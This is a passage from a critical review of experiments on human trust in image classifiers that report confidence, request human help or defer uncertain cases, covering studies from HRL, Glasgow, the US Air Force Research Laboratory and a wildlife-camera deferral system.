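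The hidden label also affects what the reliance counts mean. If the classifier requested help with a photograph it had labelled correctly and the person agreed to help, this counted as an unnecessary takeover. If the screen displayed "I Do Not Need Assistance" beside a photograph the classifier had mislabelled and the person left it alone, this counted as over-reliance. In both cases the person did what the message suggested, so a participant who always followed the messages would have made exactly as many reliance errors as there were misleading messages.

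Better self-assessment could therefore have reduced both kinds of error without changing how people judged the machine. That is still useful, since fewer errors got through and people did less needless work. But this possibility makes the counts weaker evidence about calibrated trust. Breaking down takeovers by whether the screen had requested them would help separate misleading requests from real distrust, but Warmsley and colleagues don't do this.

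### The second round

For the second round, the researchers recruited eight other people and replaced the moving threshold with the small network that predicts whether a person will assist. Reported trust was about 52% higher with the Aware classifier. Both kinds of reliance error fell again and team accuracy rose, and all three changes were significant.

In their abstract, Warmsley and colleagues report an improvement of "about 40%" in trust across the two rounds. They don't explain the figure, but it may be a rounded average of 34% and 52%, which is 43% before rounding. Their "5% improvement in team performance" is the five-point difference between 90% and 95%.

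The rise from 34% to 52% does not show that the second rule for requesting help was better, because different people took part in each round and the researchers did not test the difference between rounds. Relative increases also depend on the starting point. A gain of 20 points is an increase of about 34% from a start of 59, but about 53% from a start of 38.

The second round did repeat the first with new participants, though, which makes it less likely that the first result came from a few unusual people. It can't rule out problems with the task itself, because both rounds used photographs from the same two hand-picked sets and showed the same feedback before each trust rating.

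### Three possible sources of the extra trust

When the classifier mislabelled a photograph, a participant in an Unaware session might have seen "I Do Not Need Assistance", then the wrong label with a high confidence score in green, and then a drop in the team score. In an Aware session, the system was more likely to ask for help. If the participant agreed, the team score stayed the same or rose, and the classifier's wrong label appeared beside a low confidence score in red. Participants rated their trust after seeing all of this.

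The team score alone could have changed the ratings. People saw it fall towards 72 in one partnership and stay near 87 in another, which gave them a reason to prefer the second. The extra trust still had a real basis, since better requests kept the score up. But people at work rarely have a running score, and without one they might take much longer to notice that one machine's requests are better than another's, or might not notice at all.

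The displayed confidence could have had an effect separate from that of the requests for help. A machine that is wrong at 95% confidence looks worse than one that is wrong at 10%, even if neither requests help. Warmsley and colleagues modelled their task on an earlier Glasgow study, in which showing confidence did not raise trust. They suggest that this was because the scores in that study were class probabilities. Their own results fit that explanation but don't test it, because the requests and the displayed confidence came from the same self-assessment and changed together.

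To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the basis for requests and the scores on the screen independently. One group could get requests based on the learned scores while the screen displayed class probabilities, and another could get the reverse. Hiding the team score from some participants would show how much of the trust depended on it. The adaptive rule also needs its own comparison. The threshold in the first round moved with each person's behaviour, so the Aware and Unaware versions may have differed in how often they requested help as well as in how well they timed their requests. A version with the threshold fixed at 50% would show whether adapting it helped.

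The timing of failures may also have mattered. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* summarises three patterns in how trust develops, drawing on work by Yang and colleagues. Trust depends closely on its level the moment before, failures lower it more than successes raise it, and it stabilises with experience. HRL's running score would have exaggerated early failures, because one reliance error in the first five photographs puts the average at 80, while one in 50 leaves it at 98. A bad start with the Unaware classifier could have lowered the ratings for the rest of the session.

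In the survey after each session, participants reported more overall trust in the Aware classifier, consistent with their ratings. Warmsley and colleagues think self-assessment largely drove the difference, and they cite the answers to a survey question about it as support. But participants answered the survey after seeing the same scores, labels and confidence displays for 50 photographs, so the survey can't separate these three possible sources of the difference either.

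In the survey, participants rated the Aware classifier as performing better, although its labels were no more accurate. They may have meant that it worked better as a partner, which was true. But if they thought it recognised more of the photographs, they were wrong, and that belief could cause problems in a task where the classifier doesn't ask for help.

### More trust or better-matched trust

Warmsley and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that their goal is "not merely to inflate trust" and describe the increase in trust as a by-product of calibration. Their best evidence is that over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, because higher trust alone would not normally reduce both.

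The trust ratings show only that trust was higher. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that assessing calibration directly requires comparing people's trust with independent evidence of the system's performance. HRL had that evidence, since it knew the classifier was right 80% of the time, but the statistical tests compared trust between the two versions.

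A percentage increase in trust doesn't show whether trust moved closer to the classifier's accuracy. If 80 on the trust scale is the right rating for a classifier with 80% accuracy, a 34% increase from 50 to 67 brings people closer to it, but the same increase from 70 to 94 takes them from 10 points too low to 14 points too high. If the reported percentages compare average ratings on the 100-point scale, trust in the Unaware classifier must have averaged below 75 in the first round and below 66 in the second, because otherwise the increased ratings would have exceeded 100. By the same standard, people trusted the Unaware classifier too little, so some increase could have been an improvement.

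But 80 may be the wrong target, because participants were rating trust in a classifier that also told them when to step in. A machine that requests help at the right moments arguably deserves more trust than its accuracy alone would justify. When the Aware classifier displayed "I Do Not Need Assistance", its label was presumably right far more than 80% of the time. An experiment could ask people how many of the next ten labels will be right, both when the classifier asks for help and when it doesn't, and compare their answers with the classifier's actual accuracy. Another could vary the classifier's accuracy and measure whether trust rises and falls with it, which the HRL experiments could not test because both classifiers were equally accurate.

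Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, also found evidence that trust ratings don't always follow reliability. They gave people an aid for identifying colours. For one group its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups did not differ in reported trust. Behaviour and ratings happened to move together in HRL's experiments, but when they diverge, the number of errors that get through depends on people's behaviour.

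### Participants, interests and stated limits

All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL who had worked with AI or autonomous systems. Warmsley and colleagues list this as a limitation, since experience with automation affects trust. Engineers may also be quicker than other people to see what a low confidence score implies and to work out which of two classifiers gives better scores. The researchers recruited them with flyers at their own laboratory, so some may have known about the project or guessed which result their colleagues hoped for. The stakes were also low, since participants lost only points for mislabelling a photograph.

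The five researchers had a stake in the result, because they all worked for HRL and have a pending patent application for the technology. According to HRL Laboratories' *Innovation and Development Report* (2025), Boeing and General Motors jointly own the company, which develops technology for the automotive, aerospace and defence industries. An earlier HRL patent, *System and method for safety and efficacy override of an autonomous system* (Howard, Ketz and Pilly, 2022), described a way of assessing an autonomous system's competency. Pilly also worked on the trust experiments.

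Warmsley and colleagues disclose their employer and the patent application. Such interests are not unusual in industrial research, but they make outside checks more important. Anyone who wants the data needs approval from HRL's legal department, which makes even a simple reanalysis harder than it should be.

Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their task was static, and the person and the machine did the same job, whereas automation is usually most valuable when it frees people to do something else. Participants could check the machine's result after every photograph, which is often impossible in a fast-moving setting. They also acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations. They expect their results to extend to more complex work but say this needs testing. They propose experiments in which people have other tasks,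 are unsure of their own ability, and learn about the machine before they start.

Those experiments would test the result where it is most likely to fail. Someone busy with another task has less time to respond to requests and may never see whether the requests were justified. If people are unsure of the answer, they may step in when asked and still get it wrong, which almost never happened with HRL's photographs.

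### Related work since

Nobody appears to have published a replication. HRL's related research has dealt with how machines assess themselves. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) developed agents that estimate their own competence and tested them in simulators. Warmsley and colleagues cite this work as an example of self-assessment by a machine that acts over time, estimating its chance of completing a task and updating that estimate during the attempt. The work extends the method beyond single photographs, but it doesn't show how people respond.

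A master's thesis from Taiwan comes closer to an independent test, although it used a different task. In *The reciprocal influence of human and AI metacognition in human–AI collaboration* (Chiu, 2026), 65 people solved Chinese word puzzles with an AI partner. They had to sort words into groups that shared a hidden link, in puzzles modelled on the game Connections. The AI expressed how confident it was and acknowledged that it might be mistaken when working with some participants, but gave the others no such cues.

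People noticed the cues. Those who got them found more correct groups and submitted fewer wrong ones, but they did not report more overall trust or satisfaction. Chiu concludes that the cues were useful mainly because they made the AI's suggestions easier to assess.

The better puzzle results may come partly from better suggestions rather than from the cues alone, so they are not clean evidence for an effect at equal machine accuracy. The AI with cues used separate prompts to propose, criticise and finalise an answer, while the other AI used a single prompt. If anything, this makes the trust result more striking, because the AI with cues did not receive higher ratings even though its suggestions may have been better.

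Chiu's results may differ from HRL's partly because of the study designs. Each of Chiu's participants worked with only one kind of AI, while HRL's participants used both classifiers and could compare the second with the first when rating it. A system that communicates its limits well may seem more trustworthy when people can compare it with one that does so badly than when it is the only one they use, as it would be for most people.

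## A Glasgow study in which showing confidence did not raise trust

In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), the study on which HRL modelled its own, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues tested whether people trust a classifier more when they can see its confidence scores. They tried three ways of displaying the scores, and none significantly increased trust. Chiu later reported a similar finding, that people can notice an AI's confidence cues without trusting it more.

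### The experiment

Seventy-four people, mostly university students, worked through 160 photographs of animals, vehicles, food and household objects. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, labeled each one. The researchers chose the photographs so that half the labels were right. They also cropped and blurred half the photographs to make the labels harder to judge.

Each participant used four displays, for 40 photographs each. One showed only the label. The other three added a confidence score, shown as the colour of the label (red, yellow or green), as a percentage, or as a bar graph of the five most probable labels. Red meant a score below 33% and green a score above 66%, according to *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems* (Ingram, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment.

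Participants first rated how familiar they were with what the photograph showed. They then saw the label and rated its accuracy and their trust in the classifier. Finally, they kept the label or typed their own. The trust scale ran from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Entirely"), and the researchers asked people to rate their whole experience with the classifier rather than the latest label.

### Trust, reliance and preference

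| Display | Average trust | Labels accepted | Workload (0–600) | Seconds per photograph | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 44.74 | 46.21% | 224 | 16.4 | 7% |
| Colour | 45.60 | 45.27% | 231 | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.45 | 46.18% | 226 | 18.2 | 26% |
| Bar graph | 45.27 | 47.34% | 231 | 19.2 | 50% |

The differences in trust were not statistically significant (F(3,219) = 1.66, p = 0.18), but a small effect is still possible. If we treat the F value as though it came from the raw ratings rather than the ranks the researchers used, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two displays is about 2.6 points. Showing percentages might therefore have raised trust by up to about five points. A 34% rise, as in HRL's first round, would have been about 15 points, which looks very unlikely here.

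People did not report a heavier workload with the confidence displays, but they took longer, especially with the bar graph, so they probably looked at the extra information. Only 7% preferred the display without it. The bar graph may have been popular partly because it listed alternative labels, which could help someone guess what a blurred photograph showed.

Whether the label was right mattered far more than how the screen displayed confidence:

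| Photograph and label | Average trust | Labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, right label | 72.07 | 86.89% |
| Blurred, right label | 51.25 | 60.20% |
| Blurred, wrong label | 36.12 | 31.29% |
| Clear, wrong label | 23.62 | 6.62% |

Averaged over clear and blurred photographs, people accepted 19% of the wrong labels (over-reliance) and replaced 26% of the right ones (under-reliance). A useful confidence score should reduce both, but Ingram and colleagues found no sign that it did. The type of display had a small overall effect on how many labels people accepted (p < 0.05), but no two displays differed significantly, and the effect did not depend on whether the labels were right.

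The researchers don't report team accuracy, and it can't be calculated from the acceptance rates. People who rejected a label without knowing a better one typed "No" or "Don't Know", so replacing a label did not necessarily correct it.

### A follow-up with more accurate classifiers

Ingram and colleagues suspected that their classifier was too unreliable for confidence scores to make a difference. They tested this in a second experiment, in which 49 people labelled 240 new photographs with another network, SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet was right 60% of the time in half the blocks and 90% of the time in the others.

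One display showed only the label. Another added confidence as a percentage and a bar graph. A third showed the label with a heat map of the parts of the photograph that most influenced it, and the last combined the heat map with the confidence scores. The table shows average trust.

| Display | Classifier right 60% of the time | Classifier right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 52.12 | 74.89 |
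| Confidence | 55.47 | 74.82 |
| Heat map | 54.91 | 71.91 |
| Confidence and heat map | 56.90 | 73.73 |

Again, the display had no significant overall effect on trust (p = 0.38). It seemed to raise trust a little when the classifier was less accurate, but this pattern narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). It would fit earlier research described by Bennette of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, in which accurate confidence raised trust when a model's performance dropped.

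The pandemic cut recruitment short, so the follow-up could easily have missed a small effect. But average trust in the 90%-accurate classifier was practically identical with and without confidence scores, so the follow-up does not support the idea that these scores start to raise trust once a classifier is accurate enough.

People felt they understood the classifier's decisions better with the heat map, giving average ratings of 71.77 compared with 68.72 for the label alone. Ingram notes that this doesn't mean they actually understood them better. Neither feeling better informed nor preferring a display came with more trust.

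### Whether trust was already at the right level

In the 2021 experiment, the average trust rating was about 46, and the classifier was right 50% of the time. If trust ratings should match accuracy, they were only about four points too low. A 34% increase from the label-only average would have brought trust to 60, ten points too high. By that standard, it was good that showing confidence did not raise trust much.

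This comparison of the two scales is debatable. Ingram acknowledges the criticism that trust ratings may be little more than estimates of reliability. If so, the comparison is reasonable. But people's ratings didn't depend only on whether labels were right. When the classifier labelled a rowboat "speedboat", most people rejected the label, yet their trust stayed fairly high, presumably because the label was almost right.

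A rating near 50 is also hard to interpret because the slider returned to 50, the middle of the scale, after every photograph. Someone with no opinion about the classifier could have produced the same average as someone who had judged its accuracy carefully. The follow-up is easier to interpret because its classifiers' accuracies, 60% and 90%, were not at the midpoint. Averaged over the four displays, trust was about 55 for the 60% classifier and 74 for the 90% one, so a 30-point increase in accuracy raised trust by only 19 points.

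By the same standard, they trusted the 90% classifier about 16 points too little. More trust would have been better there, but showing confidence scores didn't raise it. So the defence that trust was already calibrated holds for the 2021 experiment but not for the follow-up. Ingram's thesis suggests two explanations. The more plausible one is that people saw little need for confidence scores when the classifier was nearly always right. The other is that ratings for the 90% classifier may have been too near the top of the scale to rise further, but an average of 75 leaves plenty of room.

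Average trust is a poor test of calibration. Half the labels were wrong, so ideal confidence scores would have raised trust in the right labels and lowered it in the wrong ones, and the average might not have changed. Ingram and colleagues looked for this pattern, but the gap in trust between right and wrong labels did not vary significantly with the display. This weakens the case for showing confidence more than the flat average does, because a signal that calibrated trust should have widened the gap.

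### Whether the confidence scores were too poor

Warmsley and colleagues attribute the Glasgow result to the use of class probability. Ingram confirms that the scores were the network's predicted probabilities.

AlexNet's average confidence in each of the four sets of photographs was between 49.5% and 53.6%, close to its accuracy of 50%. General overconfidence, the usual complaint about class probability, therefore can't explain the result. The match doesn't show that AlexNet is well calibrated in general, since the researchers had picked the photographs to produce that accuracy.

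The scores could still have discriminated poorly between right and wrong labels. A classifier could average 50% by giving 80% to its right labels and 20% to its wrong ones, or by giving 50% to every label. Neither the article nor the thesis reports separate averages for right and wrong labels.

Anyone could check HRL's explanation by calculating the AUROC over the 159 photographs with usable data. According to Ingram and Pollick's *Calibrating Trust Towards An Autonomous Image Classifier Dataset Overview*, the public dataset contains what this requires, which is the classifier's confidence in each label and whether the label was right. A value near 0.5 would support HRL's explanation, while a high value would mean that people had a good signal and didn't use it. Warmsley and colleagues don't report such a calculation.

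The two experiments can't settle the matter either, because HRL had no sessions without confidence scores and Glasgow had none with learned scores. Both results could be true, since class probability may add nothing to trust while a learned score adds a lot. Repeating the Glasgow experiment with only the class probabilities replaced by learned scores would test HRL's explanation directly.

One doubt about HRL's 34% is that the Unaware classifier may have lost trust by communicating badly. The Glasgow results only partly ease that doubt. Average trust in Glasgow was slightly higher with each of the three confidence displays than with the label alone, so showing class probabilities did no visible harm. But the Unaware classifier also gave people misleading advice about when to step in.

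### Other differences between the studies

Even if the Glasgow scores were poor, HRL changed much more than the scores:

| | Glasgow, 2021 | HRL |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74, mostly students | 16 engineers and scientists |
| Machine accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Photographs | Half cropped and blurred | Clear, with a single object |
| Requests for help | None | A message about help on every photograph |
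| Classifier's label | Visible before the decision | Hidden until after the decision |
| Time | About 17 seconds per photograph on average | Five seconds to decide whether to step in |
| Trust rating | Before the decision, with the slider reset to 50 | After the outcome, with earlier ratings on screen |

The difference in accuracy is probably the least important. Ingram later tested accuracies of 60% and 90%, and confidence scores did not significantly raise trust at either level. HRL's 80% lies between the two, and it would be odd if the scores raised trust only in that range.

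The visible label is a more likely explanation. On clear photographs, Glasgow participants accepted fewer than 7% of the wrong labels. They could see that the classifier had made a mistake, so they learned little from a low confidence score. HRL's participants, who couldn't see the label, could learn more from the machine's self-assessment.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. On blurred photographs, Glasgow participants accepted 31% of the wrong labels and replaced 40% of the right ones. Good confidence scores could have helped them a lot, but Ingram and colleagues found no greater benefit to trust on blurred photographs than on clear ones. Either the scores were poor, as HRL supposes, or people didn't know how to use them.

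Requests for help make the second possibility less of a problem. People who see a score of 45% have to work out whether they would do better themselves, and on a blurred photograph they might not. People who see "I Need Assistance" don't have to make that comparison. HRL's participants may have responded to the clear advice as much as to the quality of the self-assessment behind it. Ingram and colleagues suggest that people may have struggled to extract the information from their displays.

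People also need a chance to learn whether a signal is worth following. HRL's running score gave participants that chance, but participants in the Glasgow study got no feedback on their choices. With a clear photograph, they could judge for themselves whether a label with a high confidence score was right. With a blurred one, they often couldn't, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the scores were when they needed them most.

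The rating methods may have widened the gap further. Glasgow participants were supposed to rate their cumulative trust, but their ratings differed by 48 points between right and wrong labels on clear photographs, so they must have been reacting strongly to each label. Resetting the slider each time would have encouraged this. HRL participants could see their earlier ratings, so a modest preference for one classifier could accumulate over a session, whereas in Glasgow the reaction to the latest label could easily hide it.

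## US Air Force studies of calibrated and uncalibrated classifiers

The Glasgow experiments left open whether better confidence scores would have raised trust. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have tested this by giving people the same task and display, with confidence scores from two kinds of image classifier. The "uncalibrated" model is a standard neural network that gives high confidence scores to nearly all its labels, while the "calibrated" model is trained to give lower scores to labels that are likely to be wrong. Coloured borders show the model's confidence in each label. Neither model requests help, so people decide what to do.

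### Training on images from outside the categories

A network that has learned only "cat" and "dog" cannot output "neither", because softmax divides all the probability between those two categories, even for a photograph of a squirrel. If the squirrel's fur and ears produce a raw score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the class probability for "cat" is 95%. That figure only compares cat with dog and does not measure whether the animal resembles either.

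Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, trace this to the closed-world assumption that the training data include every category the network will ever encounter. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the novel category problem and lists three other situations in which a classifier may not be able to classify an image reliably: the image lies near the boundary between two categories, similar training images had unreliable labels, or there were few similar training images. A traditional classifier gives an answer in all these cases.

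Developers make two changes to train a calibrated model, according to Meyers, Murry and colleagues, in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*. They add images from outside the categories to the training set, and they modify the loss function, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a photograph of a cat, the usual penalty is −log p(cat), which is smallest when the network puts all its probability on "cat". A squirrel has no correct category, so the network needs a different target. One option is to average the penalty over both categories:

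−½ [log p(cat) + log p(dog)]

A network that gives the squirrel 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog" incurs a penalty of 1.52. An even split incurs 0.69, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the network towards 50% on squirrels while still rewarding high probabilities on clear cats and dogs. Developers hope the network will also become less confident about other images that fit its categories badly.

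There are other ways to get better confidence scores. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared methods on eight classification tasks in which the test images differed from the training images. Combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which both discourage extreme probabilities during training, produced the best-calibrated raw probabilities. Calibration also varies among standard networks, and the best calibrated in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* included recent designs that don't use convolutions. The Air Force's uncalibrated model is a convolutional network, so its constant confidence isn't typical of every classifier.

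### Fifteen photographs in fifteen seconds

*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) compared the two models in a study of 130 online participants, each of whom worked with only one model. Meyers and colleagues, who analysed written answers from the same data collection, describe the task in detail.

In each of ten rounds, participants saw 15 photographs of cats and dogs with the model's labels, about three of which were wrong, and had 15 seconds to correct any mistakes. A green border meant the model's confidence was 80% or more, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Participants started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every label that was still wrong at the end of a round, so someone who never changed anything would have lost about $7.50. After each round they learned how well they had done.

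Participants had only one second per photograph. With enough time, they could have found every error without help, since nearly anyone can tell a cat from a dog and the labels were visible. The borders could help by showing them where to look first. Someone who checked only three yellow images would have five seconds for each.

Three errors in 15 is a machine accuracy of 80%, the same as in HRL's experiments. However, Meyers and colleagues give one average for both models, which may have made different numbers of mistakes because they had different training images and loss functions. If the calibrated model made even one fewer error per round, its users had an easier job regardless of the border colours. The comparison is therefore between models of only approximately equal accuracy.

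The researchers also left squirrels and other unfamiliar animals out of this task because they wanted to concentrate on how people use the confidence display. Calibrated training, however, is meant mainly for images of such animals.

### Better performance and rising trust

People performed better with the calibrated model. Alarcon and colleagues measured trust with three kinds of rating that go back to Lee and See: performance (whether the model does its job well), purpose (whether people understand what it is for) and process (whether they understand how it works). People with the calibrated model gave it higher performance and purpose ratings over time, and their stated willingness to rely on it (reliance intentions) also rose. Process ratings did not differ between the two groups, which makes sense because a yellow border marks a label as doubtful without explaining why.

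The gradual rise fits the idea that the lack of feedback limited trust in Glasgow, because the Air Force participants could compare the borders with their results after every round.

The same team ran a second comparison, still unpublished when Harris and colleagues summarised it, in which people used both models. They made decisions faster with the calibrated model and rated its performance and purpose higher. Process ratings again did not differ overall, but they fell among people who used the calibrated model first and rose among those who used the uncalibrated model first, as we would expect if people judged each model against the other. The team concluded that people need a second model for comparison to judge trustworthiness accurately.

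This supports the suspicion that HRL's study enlarged the difference in trust by having everyone use both classifiers. That design can't be the whole explanation, because trust in the calibrated model also rose in the first Air Force comparison, where each participant saw only one model.

Higher reliance intentions are not always desirable. The questionnaire Harris and colleagues used asks, among other things, whether people would let the model make all the decisions or carry them out unmonitored. Agreeing would be over-reliance on a model that gets one label in five wrong. The calibrated model is useful because someone checks its yellow images, and a person who understood this could reasonably give it a low score.

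### What participants wrote about the models

Meyers and colleagues asked the 130 participants to describe the model's accuracy and reliability, their interactions with it and their strategy. Two raters, who did not know which model each person had used, sorted the answers into about 40 codes. The table shows how often some of these codes appeared in the calibrated group's answers relative to the uncalibrated group's.

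| Idea in the written answers | Calibrated group |
|---|---|
| The model is accurate when it is confident | 430% more often |
| Trust in the model | 300% more often |
| Distrust of the model | 47% less often |
| Using the colours or confidence levels | 176% more often |
| Checking every image by hand | 53% less often |
| The model is not ready | 200% more often |
| The model is ready | 100% less often |
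| The model needs more training | 42% less often |

These figures are hard to interpret. Meyers and colleagues counted a code as different if its frequency was above 130% or below 70% of the uncalibrated group's, so "430% more often" may mean either 4.3 or 5.3 times as often. They report no raw counts or significance tests for the codes, and one person's answers could count several times. With about 40 codes, some would pass the 30% threshold by chance.

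People with the calibrated model noticed that its confidence was informative, used the borders more and checked less by hand. One participant estimated that green labels were right about 95% of the time and yellow labels wrong about 95% of the time. If both estimates were correct and three labels in 15 were wrong, about 2.5 images per round had yellow borders. Correcting only those images would have fixed 2.4 of the three errors and brought team accuracy to about 96%, with six seconds for each yellow image. Another participant described losing bonus money until they started concentrating on the yellow borders.

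The group that expressed more trust also called its model "not ready" more often, which is odd. Yellow borders may have made the model's weaknesses more obvious, and people can trust a model's warnings without thinking it is fit to work alone. But the same group mentioned a need for more training less often and brought up readiness about half as often overall. Without raw counts, the increase in "not ready" could come from two or three people.

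The two groups called their models highly accurate about equally often. This is reassuring, because HRL's participants rated the Aware classifier as performing better even though its labels were no more accurate. But the written answers can't independently confirm the ratings, because the same people gave both.

### Accuracy and confidence varied separately

An earlier experiment at the laboratory, from which Harris and colleagues adapted their task, held machine accuracy exactly equal. Twenty-three people each used four models for five rounds of 15 images, with 18 seconds per round. The researchers set how many labels were right and how many images had yellow borders:

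| Right labels | Yellow borders | How the borders matched the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | As many yellow borders as errors |
| 14 | 5 | At least four yellow borders on right labels |
| 10 | 5 | As many yellow borders as errors |
| 10 | 1 | At least four errors with green borders |

When the model got ten labels right, people finished with significantly more correct labels with five yellow borders than with one (p = 0.001). The number of yellow borders made no significant difference when the model got 14 right. The interaction between accuracy and confidence had a partial η² of 0.12, so it accounted for 12% of the variation not explained by the other effects.

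So wrong labels with green borders hurt the team, while yellow borders on correct labels did little harm, probably because the labels were visible. A person who sees a yellow border around a correctly labelled cat can glance at it and move on. In HRL's task, where the label was hidden, a mistaken request for help usually led to an unnecessary takeover.

A programming error weakens the result somewhat. In one round with the model that performed worst, the program marked two images as wrong even if participants had corrected them. Over the five rounds, this could have lowered each person's average score by up to 0.4 correct labels per round in the condition where the researchers had predicted the lowest score. Decisions were slowest with that model, but not significantly slower than with the equally accurate model that had five yellow borders, and the sample was too small to test decision time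 well.

In *Are you sure about that?*, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) also had each participant use models that varied in accuracy and confidence, and measured trust as well. In most comparisons, people found the model with low accuracy and high confidence less trustworthy and trusted it less. They also performed worse and took longer with it. Harris and colleagues, describing this work, add that confidence mattered less when the model performed well.

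This result is the closest the Air Force series comes to confirming HRL's central claim that, when two models are equally inaccurate, people tend to trust one that marks its errors more than one that doesn't. It also suggests that accurate confidence helps less when there are few errors to mark. Ingram's follow-up pointed to the same pattern, but the effect was not significant.

### Errors on unfamiliar animals

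Harris and colleagues then asked whether it matters what kind of error a model marks. They recruited another 130 people online and assigned each to one of two models. Both models got five of 15 labels wrong, and both put a yellow border on every error and a green border on every right label. One model's errors were all on cats and dogs, the categories it had learned, while the other's were all on small mammals such as squirrels, which participants knew it couldn't classify. Participants could correct a label to "cat", "dog" or "other".

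| Measure | Errors on unfamiliar animals | Errors on cats and dogs | p | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance rating (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.14 | 0.127 | 0.27 |
| Purpose rating (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.81 | 0.728 | 0.06 |
| Process rating (1–5) | 3.18 | 2.85 | 0.039 | 0.37 |
| Reliance intentions (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.51 | 0.729 | 0.06 |
| Errors corrected per round, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 | 0.001 | 0.29 |
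| Seconds to correct an error | 9.10 | 9.65 | 0.026 | 0.20 |

People felt that they understood the model better when its errors were on unfamiliar animals. Their written answers suggest that this was because they could explain those errors by saying that the model had learned only cats and dogs, while people in the other group had to guess at causes such as lighting, camera angle or breed. But the evidence from the ratings is weak, because with six outcomes tested, a p-value of 0.039 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

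People who saw squirrels were faster but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, corrected fewer errors. The difference in corrections would remain significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Harris and colleagues suggest that it may be spurious because it is so small, about a third of an image per round. But a small difference can still be real, and this one is the least likely of the six to be due to chance.

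They also suggest that people may have become complacent and stopped looking carefully because the model marked every unfamiliar animal. That explanation doesn't fit the scoring very well. Every error had a yellow border, so someone who ignored the green images and corrected all the yellow ones would have got a perfect score. Complacency could have lowered the score only if people were careless with the yellow images. Some may instead have left a mislabelled squirrel alone because the task seemed to be about cats and dogs.

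Neither group took full advantage of the borders. People missed 15% of the errors in one group and 9% in the other, although every error was marked. Some wrote that they had noticed that only yellow labels were wrong but checked everything anyway. One complained that having to check every box "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". Average reliance intentions were below the midpoint of the scale in both groups. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola make the general point that more information about a system doesn't always raise trust, because it can also reveal the system's problems.

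The word "calibrated" is misleading for these models, because their borders perfectly separated correct labels from incorrect ones but were poorly calibrated. A model that divides its probability between "cat" and "dog" always gives its chosen label at least 50%, so a well-calibrated model would be right on at least half of the images it marked with a yellow border. In this experiment, the model was wrong on all of them.

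### Marking doubt without asking for help

The gains in trust and performance in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* came from only 16 people, all HRL employees. The Air Force researchers found effects in the same direction in much larger groups recruited online, who could lose money by missing errors. They also showed that a good signal can help people who can see the machine's labels, at least when they have little time. Glasgow participants spent far longer on each photograph, so they had less need for a signal about where to look.

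Trust rose without any requests for help, so requests aren't necessary for the effect, but they may add to it. A yellow border leaves people to decide whether to check the label, while HRL's "I Need Assistance" message told them what to do. Some participants in the Air Force studies paid little attention to the colours, and because nobody saw a request, the studies don't show whether one would have persuaded them to check. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same confidence scores and adding a request to the yellow images for only one group.

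The Air Force studies also had no group that saw labels without borders. Green borders on wrong labels may have lowered trust in the uncalibrated model, just as bad advice may have lowered trust in HRL's Unaware classifier.

The Air Force scores also don't show whether better signals reduce unnecessary takeovers, as HRL reported they do. Harris and colleagues counted only the errors that people corrected. Someone who checked the five yellow images and all ten correctly labeled ones, leaving the correct labels alone, could get the same score as someone who checked only the yellow images, despite doing three times as much checking.

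## Telling people that a wildlife-image model has deferred

Deferral determines which cases a person works on, and it can also signal that the model was uncertain. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effect of that signal. Participants saw only images that a wildlife classifier had deferred, and the researchers varied what they told participants about the classifier's output. People were slightly more accurate when they knew it had deferred, and less accurate when they saw its prediction.

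### How the classifier chooses what to defer

The images come from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label photographs from motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. The classifier's job is to filter out these empty images before anyone identifies species. For each image x it produces a score m(x) between 0 and 1, its confidence that the image contains an animal. The system defers when the score falls within an interval:

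defer if θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂

Outside the interval, the classifier's answer stands. To choose the two thresholds, Bondi and colleagues tried many pairs on images that volunteers had already labelled. For each pair, they calculated how accurate the team would have been if the volunteers' recorded answers had replaced the classifier's on the deferred images. They wanted the pair that solves

maximise accuracy(θ₁, θ₂) subject to deferral rate(θ₁, θ₂) ≤ r

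where r is the largest share of images that people have time to check. They settled on a rate of 1%. By their estimate, this would leave people about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, and at most 3 hours of work instead of 302.

On the data used to choose the thresholds, the classifier was right 97.2% of the time and an individual volunteer 96.1%. Perfect allocation, which always picks whichever of the two is right, would reach 99.4%. On a separate test set, the classifier was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the interval picked out images on which the classifier was little better than a coin toss.

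But the interval deferred only 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. By calculation, these included roughly 550 of the classifier's errors, and about 3,300 remained in the other images. Even someone who labelled every deferred image correctly would have fixed only about one error in seven.

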